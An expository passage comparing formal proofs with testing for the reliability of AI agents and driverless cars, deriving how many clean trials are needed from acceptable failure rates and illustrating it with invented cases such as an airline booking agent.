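Proofs and tests also fail in different ways. Equations may omit wheel slip, but a physical test includes it whether or not anyone thought of it. But a proof's assumptions are explicit, so a designer can have the car measure its grip and slow down when the assumption about grip fails. Testing relies on the assumption that use will resemble the trials, which is much harder to monitor because it covers every condition that might matter, including those nobody has considered.

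Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by building something easier to analyse. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Kästner (2015) doubts that engineers should estimate delays statistically on a processor whose timing nobody can guarantee, when they could choose a predictable processor and prove an upper limit on how long a program will take. A layered agent that has to brake on time would also benefit from a predictable processor.

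### How much testing is enough

The amount of testing required depends on how often people will use the agent and how many failures they can accept. Let V be the number of uses before the agent or its surroundings change significantly, and F the average number of failures that would be acceptable over those uses. The acceptable failure rate is F/V, so by the rule of three the number of clean trials required is

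N = 3V/F

If even one failure would be too many, F is less than 1, so there must be more than three trials for every use. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

| Failure | Uses before the next change | Acceptable failures | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck | 300 | 10 | 90 |
| Airline's agent sends a confusing reply | 1 million | 10,000 | 300 |
| Airline's agent wrongly cancels a booking | 1 million | 100 | 30,000 |
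| Airline's agent deletes the booking database | 1 million | 0.01 | 300 million |

For the vacuum cleaner and the confusing reply, testing is clearly enough, and a theory would add little that users need. Wrongful cancellations are a borderline case because running 30,000 varied trials may be feasible once, but perhaps not after every update. For the deleted database, testing alone cannot work. But the last three rows describe the same agent, so the airline needs a guarantee about one action rather than a theory of everything the agent does. It could withhold permission to delete the database, or put a verified check in front of that command.

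Testing can also answer some safety questions about driverless cars before their software changes, but not others. In the imagined fleet that changes its software every four weeks, each version drives 20 million miles. At the rates Waymo publishes, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 13, so a month is long enough to tell whether a new version is still much safer than human drivers. To reach a conclusion about deaths, the fleet would have to keep one version unchanged for more than a year without a fatality.

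Testing can replace a theory when failures are frequent and minor and the agent changes slowly, but not when failures are rare and catastrophic. Testing falls further short as more people use the agent, or as its software and surroundings change faster. Even then, a partial theory may be enough if it covers the specific failure that people cannot accept.
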